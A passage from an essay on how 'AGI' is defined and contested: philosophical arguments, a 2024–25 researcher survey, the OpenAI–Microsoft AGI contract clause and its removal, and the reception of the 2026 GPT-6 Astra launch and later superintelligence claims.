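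The shopper can settle the matter by cutting the apple open, and Maudlin's argument likewise gives us reason to look inside the machine or ask it questions that an imitation would get wrong. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show what we would find. When another commenter asked whether very good results could be enough by themselves, Maudlin said no and cited a look-up table like Block's. Such a table shows that intelligence can't be defined in terms of behaviour, but behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence.

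### Dropping the term

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that humans have general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that humans have it. They argue that evolution fitted people for a small range of tasks and that we feel general only because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better.

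Before the paper appeared, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

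Both claims can be true, because generality is a matter of degree. A general practitioner doesn't treat every disease, but the name still distinguishes her from a heart surgeon. A human is far more general than a chess program and far less general than an imaginary machine that can solve everything. Goldfeder and colleagues reject most definitions of AGI as inconsistent because the definitions call human abilities general, but this objection only works if "general" means "without limit".

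They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would judge progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Speed of learning is a matter of degree, so it suits the subject better than a single announcement. However, the new term also has a cut-off, because the system must exceed humans at everything important. They reject the definition in OpenAI's charter because testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks, but their own proposal needs such a list too.

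### What researchers said when someone asked

Højer and colleagues asked the 303 researchers in their survey whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About 71% disagreed, and about 60% disagreed when asked about future systems based on similar technology. Among senior researchers, 77% disagreed, while about 56% of students agreed. In another question, respondents ticked the things they considered intelligent. More ticked ants than LLM chatbots, and more ticked chatbots than amoebas.

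These answers are about "intelligence", not AGI or human-level intelligence, and they date from the winter of 2024–25. The researchers volunteered, mostly through mailing lists and social media, and most worked at universities. The survey is good evidence that many specialists were sceptical then, but poor evidence of what they think of the models of late 2026.

Højer and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no format may misdescribe the matter. They chose it to keep the survey manageable, and recommend that future studies ask fewer questions in more detail or use another method. The four-point scale doesn't solve the problem, because "strongly agree" records how sure someone is that the label applies, not how much intelligence a system has. Someone who is certain that LLMs are slightly intelligent could choose that answer.

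The survey also offers a rare way to check whether experts move the bar, because respondents named their criteria before the successes of 2026. Generalization was the most common criterion, named by 86%, and 37% thought that tests of generalization, such as Chollet's puzzles, measure intelligence. Another 62% said no adequate test existed. The answers were anonymous, so researchers can't survey the same people again, but repeating the survey with a similar group would show whether generalization lost support after models did well on such tests.

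Opinion may have shifted towards crediting language models with understanding. In 2022, another survey of language researchers found an even split on whether models trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. In the later survey, only 36% said that LLMs lacked language understanding. This is weak evidence of a shift because the questions and samples differ, but it is the opposite of what the AI effect would predict.

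### A contract that depended on the label

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in it. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this arrangement through the companies' public statements.

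The charter's definition is too vague to decide a dispute like that. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition the year before. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about 100 billion dollars. Profits depend on sales as well as intelligence, so a modest system that sold well could qualify, and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away might not. The companies could also still disagree about whether OpenAI had reached the threshold. Profits look easier to measure than intelligence, but the wording concerned the *ability* to generate them, which someone would have to estimate.

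Fortune (2025) explains that OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried it might do so too early. OpenAI stood to gain from a low bar and Microsoft from a high one. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft (2025) said OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032, even if they reached AGI.

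A panel's decision can be final even though there is no boundary for it to find. Six months later the companies removed the need for a panel by replacing the AGI condition with fixed dates and a payment cap. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the clause is gone.

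Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI may carry a similar condition. The Standard relayed a report in The Information that 35 billion dollars of it could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to GeekWire, later filings confirm that a stock market listing can trigger further investment, as can a second event whose definition is redacted.

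### The "AGI era"

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. News reports differed on whether OpenAI itself was claiming AGI. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI isn't officially calling it AGI, and Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term.

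Under the October 2025 terms, an official declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September, the published terms attached no consequence to the word "AGI", so Brockman could use it freely.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, a research association, replied on 10 September that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It checked Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed. It also warned against crediting Astra with a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, because a different OpenAI model had produced it. Counting several systems' results as one system's inflates its record, in the same way that a human baseline is inflated when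 it pools different people's answers.

One standard, set out in OpenAI's charter, is that a system outperforms people at most work. The launch figures do not show whether Astra meets it, because they lack scores from people on the same tasks. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores sound too low to meet the standard, but people might score lower.

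Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. By the charter's standard, speed counts in Astra's favour, since an employee who does the same work in a tenth of the time outperforms the others. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, wants a system that reasons better than we do after reading far less than we have, a test that Astra would fail and that every human would fail by definition.

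By November some people were describing AI as superintelligent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Inc. Russia reports that the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, but that the institute offering a prize for a proof had not yet recognized it. On 22 November Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he did not say which model he meant.

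LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a fair reply to a claim of general superiority, because a proof is evidence of very high ability in only one subject. It also fits the emphasis on speed of learning in the paper he had co-written in February. But the comparison holds cars to a stricter standard, since few teenagers can drive in all conditions after 20 hours.

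Altman told an audience on 1 December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and whose 2007 definition Marcus cites, was more restrained, raising his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November. He evidently thinks a machine can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still lack something AGI requires.
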